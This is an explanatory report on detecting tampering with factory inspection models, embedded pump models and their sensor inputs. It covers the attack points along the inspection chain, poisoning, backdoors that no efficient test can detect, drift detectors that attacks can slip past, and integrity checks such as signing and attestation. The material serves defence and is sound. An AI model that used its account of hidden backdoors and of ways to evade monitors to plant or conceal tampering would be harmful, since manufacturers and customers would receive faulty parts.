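# Detecting tampered AI models and sensor inputs in factories and manufactured products

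## Factory and product AI, and where it can be altered

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence mostly for narrow, repetitive judgements. A model sorts photographs of parts into good and bad, estimates when a bearing will fail, or suggests a new oven temperature. Some manufacturers also build small models into the goods they sell. In all these cases, the model takes in sensor readings, and its output either moves something physical or prompts a person to do so. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office computing.

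Tampering means deliberately changing such a model, the data used to build it or the sensor readings that go into it. The symptoms are usually minor, such as a few more rejected parts or a few fewer alarms. Tampering is hard to detect mainly because a worn tool or a dirty lens can produce the same symptoms, and worn tools are far more common than sabotage.

### A camera station and a pump

The first of two running examples is a camera model that passes or rejects parts at the end of a production line. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes one that Bosch uses in series production to inspect fuel injector needles. A motor turns each needle in steps of 20 degrees under an LED bar, and two cameras take 18 pictures each. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that reads sensors and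 drives machines on a production line, synchronizes the motor and cameras. One neural network outlines small defects on the seat, the end of the needle with the critical sealing line. A second network classifies the shaft as good or bad. Fixed rules then turn both networks' results into a verdict, OK or NOK ("not OK").

The other example is a small vibration model on a microcontroller inside a pump that a customer has already bought and installed. Ney and Wehn (2025), in *ECNN*, designed a network for roughly this job. It takes 800 acceleration readings in each of three directions and outputs "normal" or "abnormal". Their data came from 633 pumps made by KSB. They kept the network small enough for battery-powered devices but had not yet put it on one. In *Pump anomaly detection based on vibrations*, engineers at the chip maker STMicroelectronics ran a pump model in real time on a small sensor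 board.

Plant engineers often sort equipment with the Purdue model, a ladder of levels that runs from the sensors on a machine up to the business offices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies at home and abroad, places typical uses of AI on that ladder:

| Level | Equipment | Typical AI |
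|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Mainly a source of data for models elsewhere |
| 1, local control | PLCs | Small pre-trained models, e.g. for spotting anomalies locally |
| 2, local supervision | Operator screens, supervisory systems | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3, whole site | Production management, data archives | Maintenance prediction, advice to operators |
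| 4–5, business | Office and company networks | Language models and AI agents for workflows and data analysis |

The camera station spans levels 1 and 2. The pump doesn't fit the levels well, for two reasons. The table treats field devices as sources of data, but the project in Fraunhofer CCIT's *Efficient condition monitoring through vibrations* runs the model inside the vibration sensor. Also, a pump in the field is part of the customer's system of levels rather than its maker's.

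### From the part to the reject arm

A camera's verdict can be altered at many points, starting with the part itself. Anyone who handles the needles before they reach the station, including suppliers, can change how the surface looks, either on purpose or by accident, such as by leaving an oil film. The operator sees a sharp picture of a surface that may look odd or fine, and can at least pull the needle out and check it by hand.

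Lighting is another place where an inspection system can be altered. *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection* (Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski, 2025) describes a smart camera (one with its own processor) run at a 15-millisecond exposure with the lamps at 60% intensity, and lists sensitivity to lighting among the system's limits. Krishnaraj and Chopade also tie their results to stable optical conditions. They trained the shaft network on pictures with small random changes in brightness and contrast, but left such changes out for the seat network to preserve faint defects. That probably makes the seat network less tolerant of a dimmer lamp. A technician or a cleaner can reach the lamp, and anyone with access to the settings can change the exposure. The pictures would be slightly darker, but someone would have to compare them with last month's to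 notice.

The sensor step includes the lens, its protective cover and the position of the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes how a small scratch can change a vision model's output while looking like ordinary damage. Position matters because Bosch's engineers used a calibration target at a fixed distance to convert the tolerances on the drawing from millimetres into pixels. If a maintenance worker knocks the camera closer, the needle looks slightly bigger in the image, so a limit of 28 by 28 pixels represents a smaller physical size. The station then applies the wrong tolerance even though its software is unchanged.

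Pictures or finished results then travel over the plant network. *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)* describes vision stations exchanging data with PLCs, supervisory systems and manufacturing information systems. IT staff, outside contractors and anyone who has broken into a connected computer can therefore reach this link. If the same altered data feed both the PLC and the operator's screen, the screen shows false information that matches what the PLC received. Maślanka and colleagues programmed the PLC to verify each result three times before acting, which cut false classifications by 28% compared with the camera alone. Repeated checks help against momentary errors but should do much less against a persistent alteration, which would produce the same wrong result each time.

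Software prepares each picture for the model. At Bosch, it shrinks the shaft images to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales their brightness values. A programmer or a vendor's update can change this step without affecting the archived originals. To detect the change, somebody has to run the stored picture through an approved copy of the software and compare the result with the original verdict.

The model file holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs. Anyone who trains, delivers or installs the model can replace the file, and so can anyone with permission to write to the disk. The operator may notice nothing when this happens. An integrity check would expose the replacement by testing whether the file is still identical to an approved version. The check usually compares hashes, short values computed from a file that change if any bit of the file changes.

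When the station starts up, the computer copies the weights from disk into working memory and uses that copy to run the model. A memory fault or a malicious program on the same machine can alter the copy while the file on disk still matches its hash, so the operator can notice the change only through the station's verdicts. A restart reloads the correct weights but may also erase evidence of the change.

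The decision threshold can also be altered, and it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The seat network in the Bosch tests kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.50, and ten rules about size, place and number decided which of those counted. The shaft failed if at least three of its 18 pictures looked bad. In the setup that Maślanka and colleagues built, staff could legitimately adjust tolerances from the operator panel. Krishnaraj and Chopade show that adding the rules reduced the number of good needles rejected from 159 to 30 out of 276, with the same weights and detections. An integrity check on the weights would have passed before and after. An operator would see the reject rate change, but would have to look for the changed setting to find it.

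In the last step of inspection, a mechanism pushes rejected parts off the line. *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (2025) describes a machine whose mechanical side consists of pneumatic clamps, electromagnetic push rods and solenoid valves. Someone with access to the PLC program, or just to the air hose, can alter the machine so that the mechanism no longer follows the model's verdict. The part then goes on to the customer even though the log records a rejection. Counting the parts in the reject bin catches this tampering, which analyzing the model would miss.

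### What changes when the pump leaves the factory

Almost every check in that chain relies on somebody being nearby, but the pump may sit in a cellar that nobody visits for months, or on a site where strangers walk past it. In *TinyML Security*, a survey of the security of machine learning on microcontrollers, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the hardware is part of the problem. One typical board in their comparison has 640 kilobytes of memory, against 8 gigabytes in a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Strong encryption and authentication take up memory that the model also needs. Of about 347 publications on the field from 2015 to 2023, they counted only nine that dealt with security.

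They also rated attacks on a standard ten-point severity scale. Tampering with a remote model update scored 7.5, and rewriting the device's memory through a physical connection scored 6.1. Adversarial inputs and backdoors (both defined below) scored 4.2. The low scores partly reflect an assumption that the attacker needs physical access, which lowers the severity rating, but getting physical access to an unattended pump isn't very hard. Remote updates let the maker repair a thousand pumps, but one bad file could reach them by the same route.

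The maker can see only what the pump transmits. KSB sells a cloud service that checks vibration and temperature at regular intervals, so nobody needs to be on site. In the Fraunhofer CCIT design, the sensor analyses the vibrations itself and does not need to send the raw data, which saves energy. But if the device sends only its result, the maker has no data to recheck it against.

Tampering is harder to detect when a model adapts after it ships. STMicroelectronics moved its board to a second water circuit and retrained the model there in a few seconds. The retrained weights differ from the shipped version, so a hash comparison with the factory copy fails even though nobody has tampered with the device. Ney and Wehn leave the weights alone and adjust a single number for each pump. They start it high, so that the model raises many false alarms on normal data, and lower it until false alarms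 fall below 10%. The method assumes that a new pump runs normally at first use. If the readings in that first period are wrong for any reason, the number is calibrated to a wrong baseline from then on. The network's accuracy was 73.0% with one fixed value for all pumps, 81.5% with this adjustment, and 89.4% with the best possible value for each pump.

### Three kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker must control.

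An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker changes the needle, the picture or the vibration signal but leaves the model as it was, so every integrity check on the model will pass.

Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model. Vassilev and colleagues also use the word for direct changes to a model's parameters. The narrower sense is more useful in a factory because a swapped weight file and corrupted training images require different checks. A hash check can detect the swapped file, but not data poisoning that happened before the manufacturer's own staff trained, approved and hashed the model.

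A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or people would notice the behaviour. Passing an ordinary acceptance test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, since a model with one can classify hundreds of test needles correctly if none of them carries the trigger. When the backdoor comes from poisoned data, the attacker needs control over the training data and, later, over an input.

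A changed tolerance or a disconnected valve belongs to none of these because it is ordinary sabotage of software or machinery. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, but an operator has to deal with those as well as attacks on the AI itself.

### Drift, which needs no attacker

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between the data and the right answer. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) call it virtual drift when only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, and real drift when there is a change in P(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer given input x.

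Suppose a new supplier delivers shinier steel. The pictures change, but the standard for a good needle does not, so this is a change in the inputs. Now suppose the customer tightens the limit on scratches. The pictures stay the same, but some of them now require a different verdict, and a monitor that checks only the pictures would miss the change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, about network traffic, that a change can still invalidate the decision when it leaves the distribution of the data untouched, and that such a change is harder to observe.

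An ageing lamp can cause both. It darkens the pictures, which changes the inputs. It can also change the correct answer for the same pixels, because a faint grey mark that used to be harmless may now be a deep scratch seen in poor light.

Drift also differs in speed. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, give formal definitions, which translate into factory terms fairly easily:

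- Sudden drift is a switch at one point in time, such as a new recipe from Monday's first batch, or a replacement lamp of another brand.
- Incremental drift moves through many intermediate states. A grinding wheel wears, and each needle comes out very slightly rougher than the one before.
- Gradual drift mixes old and new, with the new taking a growing share. If the mixing starts at part t₁ and ends at part t₂, the new share at part j is (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁). A factory that uses up its old steel over 1,000 needles while the new supplier's steel comes in would have about one needle in four from the new steel around the 250th.
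- Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, such as a recipe that the plant runs every second week.

The literature does not distinguish consistently between gradual and incremental drift. Khan and Sadaoui list slow degradation of machinery under gradual drift, although steady wear better fits their own description of incremental drift. They also mention that some researchers treat one as a variant of the other.

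### Misses, false alarms and what the scores hide

The Bosch test used 380 needles, of which 104 were bad. The table gives the counts for the two networks alone, where any detection led to rejection, and for the networks with the acceptance rules added.

| | Networks only | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bad needles rejected | 104 | 104 |
| Bad needles passed (misses) | 0 | 0 |
| Good needles rejected (false alarms) | 159 | 30 |
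| Good needles passed | 117 | 246 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 39.5% | 77.6% |
| F1 | 56.7% | 87.4% |

Recall is the share of bad needles that the station rejected, which was 104 out of 104. Precision is the share of rejected needles that were bad, which with the rules is 104 out of 134. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value of either lowers it. The same formulas apply to a tampering detector, where a miss is a manipulation that goes unnoticed and a false alarm is an untampered part, reading or model that the detector flags.

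Perfect recall on 104 bad needles is a good result, but it does not prove that the station catches every bad needle. A station that missed nearly 3% of them would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 104. Precision also depends on how common bad needles are, and more than a quarter of the test needles were bad, a rate no working factory would accept.

The results also depend on what is counted. In single pictures, the seat network found only 37.2% of the defects that people had marked. The station as a whole could still catch every bad needle, because it needs only one piece of evidence from many views. For the pumps, Ney and Wehn report that their final method was 86.9% accurate and correctly flagged at least one abnormal sample for 99.1% of the pumps. But about two thirds of all their samples were abnormal, so a device that sounded the alarm constantly would be right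 on two thirds of the samples and score 100% on the per-pump measure.

### Noticing a change and explaining it

If the reject rate at the camera station doubles overnight, a counter is enough to detect the change. Attribution means deciding whether the change comes from an attack, a fault or a changed environment. The counter can't help with this, because a new supplier, a lamp problem and an altered tolerance can all produce the same rise in rejects.

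More refined monitors have the same problem. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) presents a method for industrial 3D printing that targets changes in the relation between input and output. The method can also react when only the inputs have changed, because the model predicts poorly outside the conditions of its training. A reaction therefore doesn't establish which kind of drift occurred, let alone whether someone caused it deliberately. Korycki and Krawczyk stated in 2020 that existing drift detectors could not distinguish real drift from drift that an attacker had faked.

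Most of the evidence that can distinguish between the explanations comes from outside the data stream. A maintenance log may record that somebody changed the lamp at six in the evening. A hash may show that the model file is not the approved one. Running a known-answer test, in which a reference needle with a known defect goes through the station, shows whether the whole chain still gives the right verdict, but not which link has failed. Much of this evidence is missing for the pump, so the maker may have to send someone to inspect it.

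A plant loses money whether it mistakes wear for an attack or an attack for drift. In the first case, it stops the line and calls in investigators because of a worn grinding wheel. In the second, it would normally retrain the model on recent data, and the model would learn to treat the manipulated readings as normal.

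## What theory says about detecting tampering from data alone

Suppose a plant has only its pictures or readings, with no maintenance log, no approved copy of the model and nobody to check the lamp. Statistics and cryptography then set fairly exact limits on how well anyone could tell an attack from ordinary drift. The limits are mostly discouraging, but each rests on assumptions that a plant can sometimes make false.

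### Drifted or attacked

A test is any rule that takes one window of data, such as an hour of pictures from the camera station, and outputs "drifted" or "attacked". Windows follow some probability distribution D if the lamp is ageing, and another distribution, A, if somebody has tampered with it. The test's false alarm rate α is the probability that it outputs "attacked" for a drifted window, and its miss rate β is the probability that it outputs "drifted" for an attacked one.

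Let S be the set of windows for which the test outputs "attacked". Then α = D(S) and β = 1 − A(S), and adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [A(S) − D(S)].

The difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance between A and D, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of windows. So the two error rates of any test, whether it uses a simple threshold or the largest neural network, add up to at least one minus that distance.

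Here is an invented example in which the test uses only the average brightness of each window:

| Brightness | Ageing lamp (D) | Tampered lamp (A) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Normal | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Bright | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

The largest gap is for dark windows, so the distance is 0.2 and the error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A test that outputs "attacked" for every dark window reaches that minimum, with 50% false alarms and 30% misses. No plant would accept 50% false alarms. If the plant allows only 5%, the bound implies that any test misses at least 75% of attacked windows. The best available rule in this example flags one dark window in ten at random and misses 93% of attacked windows.

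More data can help a lot. With 100 independent windows, the plant could count the dark ones and raise an alarm at 60 or more, which would give about 3% false alarms and 1% misses. But consecutive windows are not independent, because a lamp that has dimmed stays dim, so 100 of them may contain little more information than one.

If the two distributions are the same, the distance between them is zero and the error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than a coin toss. More windows of data or a better model won't help. For example, if somebody secretly swaps in an old lamp, the pictures look the same as if the original lamp had aged. Only evidence from outside the pictures, such as a record of who opened the lamp housing, can show which happened.

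The bound also describes the best case for the defender, a tester who knows both distributions exactly. In practice the plant has seen plenty of drift and probably no attacks, and the attacker can partly choose what A looks like. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, point out that attackers can change either the inputs or the relation between inputs and right answers. Classifying drift as virtual or real therefore doesn't show whether it is malicious. They built a detector on the assumption that manipulated samples lie in regions where normal data are rare, and they report that it handled attacker-made drift well in two security datasets. This amounts to assuming that the distributions are far apart, which may be reasonable for network traffic but is harder to defend for a lamp that is 5% too dim.

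Even the easier task of noticing that something has changed can fail. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that some drifts escape common drift detectors, and in simulations of such cases at least 90% of runs gave no statistical sign of drift. They also proved that combining detectors can reduce the range of drifts that escape but not eliminate it. How a plant sets up its detector also affects which ordinary drifts it finds. On pressure data from a water network, their detector mostly picked up weekends when it compared single days and a leak when it compared whole weeks.

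### When attacks are rare

A detector with low error rates can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose one window in 100,000 contains manipulated data, and a detector catches 99% of those while raising a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million windows, 100 contain manipulated data, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the remaining 9,999,900. The share of alarms that are real is

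99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

The detector's recall is 99% and its precision is about 1%, as those terms were used for the fuel injector needles. On a test bench where half of the windows contained manipulated data, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. Interpreting a vendor's figures therefore requires knowing how common manipulation was in the test.

At one window a minute, this detector would raise about three false alarms every two days and process a manipulated window once in ten weeks. Staff would probably stop investigating alarms long before the first real one. Raising the detection rate would barely help, because even at 100% only about 1% of alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real, the plant would have to cut the false alarm rate by a factor of 100, to about one in 100,000 windows.

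A second check can do this if its errors are independent of the detector's. If both checks have the rates above and both must react before anyone is called, they would catch 98% of manipulated windows and raise a false alarm on one clean window in a million. About 91% of alarms would then be real. Two checks that both use the pictures may not be independent, because a batch of shinier steel could set off both. A check on the settings file wouldn't react to the steel.

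The one-in-100,000 figure is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable one for a typical factory. Counting single windows is also somewhat artificial, because an altered setting usually stays altered. One incident would affect thousands of windows in a row, and a good detector should use that pattern.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test does so by adding up residuals. A residual, r, is the difference between a measured value and the value that a process model predicts. For the pump, the model might predict the bearing temperature from speed and load. After each reading, the test updates a running total:

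S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k)

It raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. The allowance k is the deviation the test tolerates at each step. Without the maximum with zero, S_t could fall far below zero during a long quiet period and later hide a real deviation. This version detects only readings that are too high, so plants usually run a mirrored one for readings that are too low.

Here is a short run with k = 0.5 and h = 3, in degrees. From the fifth reading on, tampering adds 1.0 degree to every measurement.

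| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_t | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The alarm comes at the ninth reading, five readings after the bias began. A simple limit of 2 degrees on single residuals would not have triggered an alarm at any reading.

For a constant bias b larger than k, the total grows by b − k per reading on average, so the delay is roughly h / (b − k) readings. Raising the threshold h increases the delay proportionally, but the average time between false alarms grows much faster. The next table gives approximate averages for one reading a minute, k = 0.5, and independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

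| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay, bias of 1.0 | Delay, bias of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 hours | 6 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 16 hours | 10 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 10 | 98 days | 20 minutes | 35 hours |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 seems worthwhile for the large bias, because it delays detection by ten minutes and cuts false alarms from more than one a day to about four a year. Real noise tends to cause more false alarms than this, because errors in a temperature model can persist for hours and add up just as a bias would.

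The last column shows why the test doesn't reliably find a bias smaller than k. Each reading lowers the total by 0.25 on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. An alarm comes only when a run of noise pushes the total up, and it looks like any other false alarm. A quieter sensor would make the wait longer, and with no noise the alarm would never come.

Engineers can lower k, but then the small deviations caused by a hot summer or a slightly wrong model also add up to an alarm. They often compromise by setting k to half the smallest shift worth detecting. Smaller shifts may then go unnoticed, which is fine if they do no harm. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, since a worn bearing raises the total in the same way as a false reading.

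### False readings that agree with the model

The cumulative sum cannot detect false readings that match the model's predictions, whatever the values of k and h. Suppose the pump's bearing is overheating, but the model predicts 60 degrees and the reported value is a false 60. The residual is zero, so the total stays at zero and the screen shows a healthy pump. Every other test that uses only the residual also fails, because the false readings follow the same distribution as a healthy pump's readings and the distance between the two distributions is zero.

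A model that learns from the plant's own readings makes this worse. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an industrial control system in which false readings shift so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector reacts, and the system records the false data as normal. The prediction can then follow the false reading, so the residual stays small even though neither value matches the pump's actual state.

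Only an independent measurement can expose such a reading, meaning one that doesn't share a sensor, cable, PLC or network with the measurement in doubt. For example, somebody could hold a separate thermometer against the bearing housing, or measure a needle by hand instead of relying on the camera. Two thermometers wired to the same PLC protect against a broken thermometer but not against a change inside the PLC. The independent measurement also has to be accurate enough. A handheld thermometer that may be off by 1 degree can't confirm a bias of 0.25 degrees. For a pump in an unvisited cellar, the main cost is probably sending someone there.

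### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An operator who receives a finished model from a vendor faces a similar problem. The operator has the weights, or can at least try inputs, and wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that the operator cannot detect.

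Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier h. The dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter an input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction. This is the quantity in brackets from the bound above, restricted to tests that a computer could finish in reasonable time. Such a test therefore has error rates that add up to almost 1, even if the two distributions are far apart and an unlimited computer could separate them.

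Goldwasser and colleagues proved several versions, which differ in what the tester can do and what the proof assumes:

| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can only try inputs | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Has all weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
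| Has all weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common, simple type) | Finding a sparse signal hidden in random data is hard |

The result for testers who can only try inputs relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is a very solid basis, because most of modern cryptography depends on them too. If an operator buys a sealed smart camera and can only show it parts, no practical number of test parts would reveal the backdoor. In a simplified version of the construction, the chance that a given input sets off the backdoor by accident is 2^(−n), or about one in 10^30 for n = 100. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who inspects the network itself, which is a good reason to ask a vendor for the weights.

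The results for testers who have the weights are more surprising but much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of ordinary pre-trained models don't follow any known formula, so the proof doesn't cover most networks that a factory would use for inspection.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing time. In their construction, the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, even for a tester who has every weight, so by the bound above no test can do much better than guessing. The distance shrinks roughly as √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n input values into m. Their proof requires that this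 first layer consist of fixed random numbers and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. An inspection network whose first layer was trained along with the rest doesn't meet the first condition.

They also report a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than those made with the key, so the key gives its owner no special power. This makes the backdoor less attractive to an attacker, though the operator still can't tell the backdoored model from the clean one.

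The theorems concern a dishonest trainer, not a supplier who slips bad pictures into the training set. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by such poisoning would usually leave traces that statistical tests can find. The proofs also deal with exact digital inputs, so they don't settle whether anyone could produce the required pattern on a steel needle in front of a real camera.

### The lattice results of 2026

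A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problems are to find short distances between its points. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than expected. If it solved all of them, the proof for cosine networks would rest on a false assumption.

The assumption behind the backdoor theorem looks as safe as it was before Anthropic's lattice cryptography results, or slightly safer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up exploits a special algebraic structure, which designers add to make encryption more efficient. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a further limit: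 the computation required still grows exponentially with a power of the lattice's rank, meaning the number of structured components in it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case that these lattices are secure. The proofs for sealed models and for ReLU networks don't depend on lattices.

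Breaking the assumption might give people who check models a way to test for the backdoor, but it would also endanger encryption that relies on the same mathematics.

### A trusted copy, and what it can't cover

The theorems describe an operator who has one model and nothing to compare it with. An operator who keeps a trusted copy of the approved model can detect any later change to the weights by comparing the installed file with the copy, however well the change is hidden from statistical tests. The operator doesn't need to work out what the change does. The comparison makes no errors, provided that the operator can read the file that is actually installed and that nobody has altered the copy.

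Hashes and signatures rely on cryptography, but a byte-by-byte comparison with a copy kept in a safe does not. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in December of newly found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems now in use, though these pose no immediate and widespread threat. Plants that rely on signed copies should therefore make sure they can switch to another signature method.

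As with poisoned training data, the copy doesn't help if the model already had a backdoor when the operator approved it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss some remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. A buyer can ask for proof that the vendor ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The buyer must also control the random numbers used in training, because in their constructions for fully visible models, a dishonest trainer needs to change only those numbers. Further training by the buyer doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, since they proved that some survive it.

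They also suggest averaging the model's answers over several copies of the input with random noise added. This cancels small alterations to an input only if the noise is larger than the alteration, and more noise makes the model less accurate. That loss of accuracy would matter for the needles, since the seat network has to detect faint defects.

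## Bench tests of checks on the model itself

Comparing each installed model with a trusted copy means taking a full copy to every machine. Plants can instead compare hashes protected by a digital signature. Nearly all the evidence on such checks comes from bench tests on single development boards, ordinary computers and simulated chips rather than working production lines.

### Signing and loading a model

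Digital signatures use two keys that belong together. The vendor keeps the private key secret and creates signatures with it, and anyone can check them with the public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this for AI models. At the camera station it would have four steps:

1. The vendor's program computes a hash of each file in the delivery.
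2. The program writes the hashes into one list, the manifest.
3. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The station's computer hashes the files it received, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key.

If the check passes, the files are bit for bit the ones the holder of the private key signed. The manifest can include configuration files as well as weights. At the Bosch station, the check would expose a change to the acceptance rules if the manifest listed the file that contains them. But if staff may adjust tolerances from the operator panel, somebody has to sign the settings again after every adjustment, which many plants would probably find too much trouble.

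A vendor can unknowingly sign a poisoned model, so a valid signature doesn't mean that the model is good. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures at every handover, but adds that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the station should also check the version number.

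The signature is useless if no software checks it when the model loads. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the small models on Apple devices, found no check on the weights in the loading code it covered. Altering 16 bytes of one model changed its answer on seven of eight test inputs, until a restart brought back the original weights. The only barrier was the system disk's seal, which many factory computers lack.

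Small devices often have weaker protection. Huckelberry and colleagues describe update systems for microcontrollers that accept a new model without any authentication. Implementing an existing internet standard for signed updates takes about 55 kilobytes of storage, including the network software. They consider that small enough for this class of device, so the pump's maker has little reason to leave it out.

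### Attestation from a distance

Attestation is a device's signed report of the software and model it is running, given in answer to a fresh challenge. For the pump, it would go like this:

1. The maker's server sends the pump a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected part of the pump's chip hashes the software and the model.
3. The protected part signs the hash and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
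4. The server checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with the approved one.

The random number stops anyone from replaying a report that the pump gave before the tampering, but it guarantees only that the signature is new. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash in every later report. If a pump with this design had been running since March, a report it signed today would contain the hash from March.

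A pass is therefore evidence about how the system started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it this way and adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the chip vendor.

In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built a stronger check that runs on a microcontroller board. Their protected code checks the program and the model's weights, locks out all other software, lets the program read the sensor and run the model, and then signs the result. A valid signature shows that a particular result came from the approved model and a reading from the device's own sensor. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to each run, or 0.07%, which implies that a run took about 1.2 seconds. The chip can't respond to anything else during a run, which shouldn't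 matter for a pump monitor but would for a controller that also has to stop a motor.

The proof doesn't show that the sensor was measuring the right thing. If the sensor has come loose from the pump housing, the proof is still valid. Kiri and colleagues also assume that the model provider is trustworthy and exclude physical attacks on the chip, although an unattended pump is exposed to such attacks.

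All these checks fail if somebody has compromised the checker. If a program on the camera station's own computer hashes the model, an intruder who controls that computer can make the program report a match whatever the file contains. Kiri and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the model's code out of the protected area, which cuts the code that users have to trust by about 96% compared with earlier designs. A simpler remedy for the camera station is to hash the files after starting the computer from a clean external drive, or to remove the disk and hash them on another machine. Ordinary file-integrity tools automate the hash comparison, and a later section covers a trial of them in a test factory.

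### Weights that change in memory

Hashing at startup can't detect a later change to the copy of the weights in working memory. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, recommends comparing running models with reference hashes at intervals. This should take little computation at a camera station, because a common image network takes up about 26 megabytes at one byte per weight, and an ordinary processor can hash that in a fraction of a second. The software may rearrange the weights when it loads them, so the plant would need a reference hash of the loaded copy as well as of the file.

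Checks on larger models need a shortcut. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes one for language models on personal devices, in which a protected timer triggers a check of a few layers at a time, using marks hidden in the weights. If someone has altered one of 20 layers and each round checks two layers at random, a single round misses the change 90% of the time, but 44 rounds in a row all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.9^44).

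Two designs from 2026 build the check into the chip that runs the model. Both look for flipped bits, meaning single zeros and ones that have changed in memory. Ageing, radiation and low voltage can flip bits, and so can an attacker. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an image model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. A plant would notice a collapse like that within minutes, so it matters more how well a check detects smaller damage.

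BARE-AI adds counters to the chip. They record statistics on the outputs of each network layer, such as the share of values close to zero. A detector compares these statistics with a stored profile of the clean model.

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight, at random | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Exponent bits (the size of a weight) | 95–98% | 2–3% |
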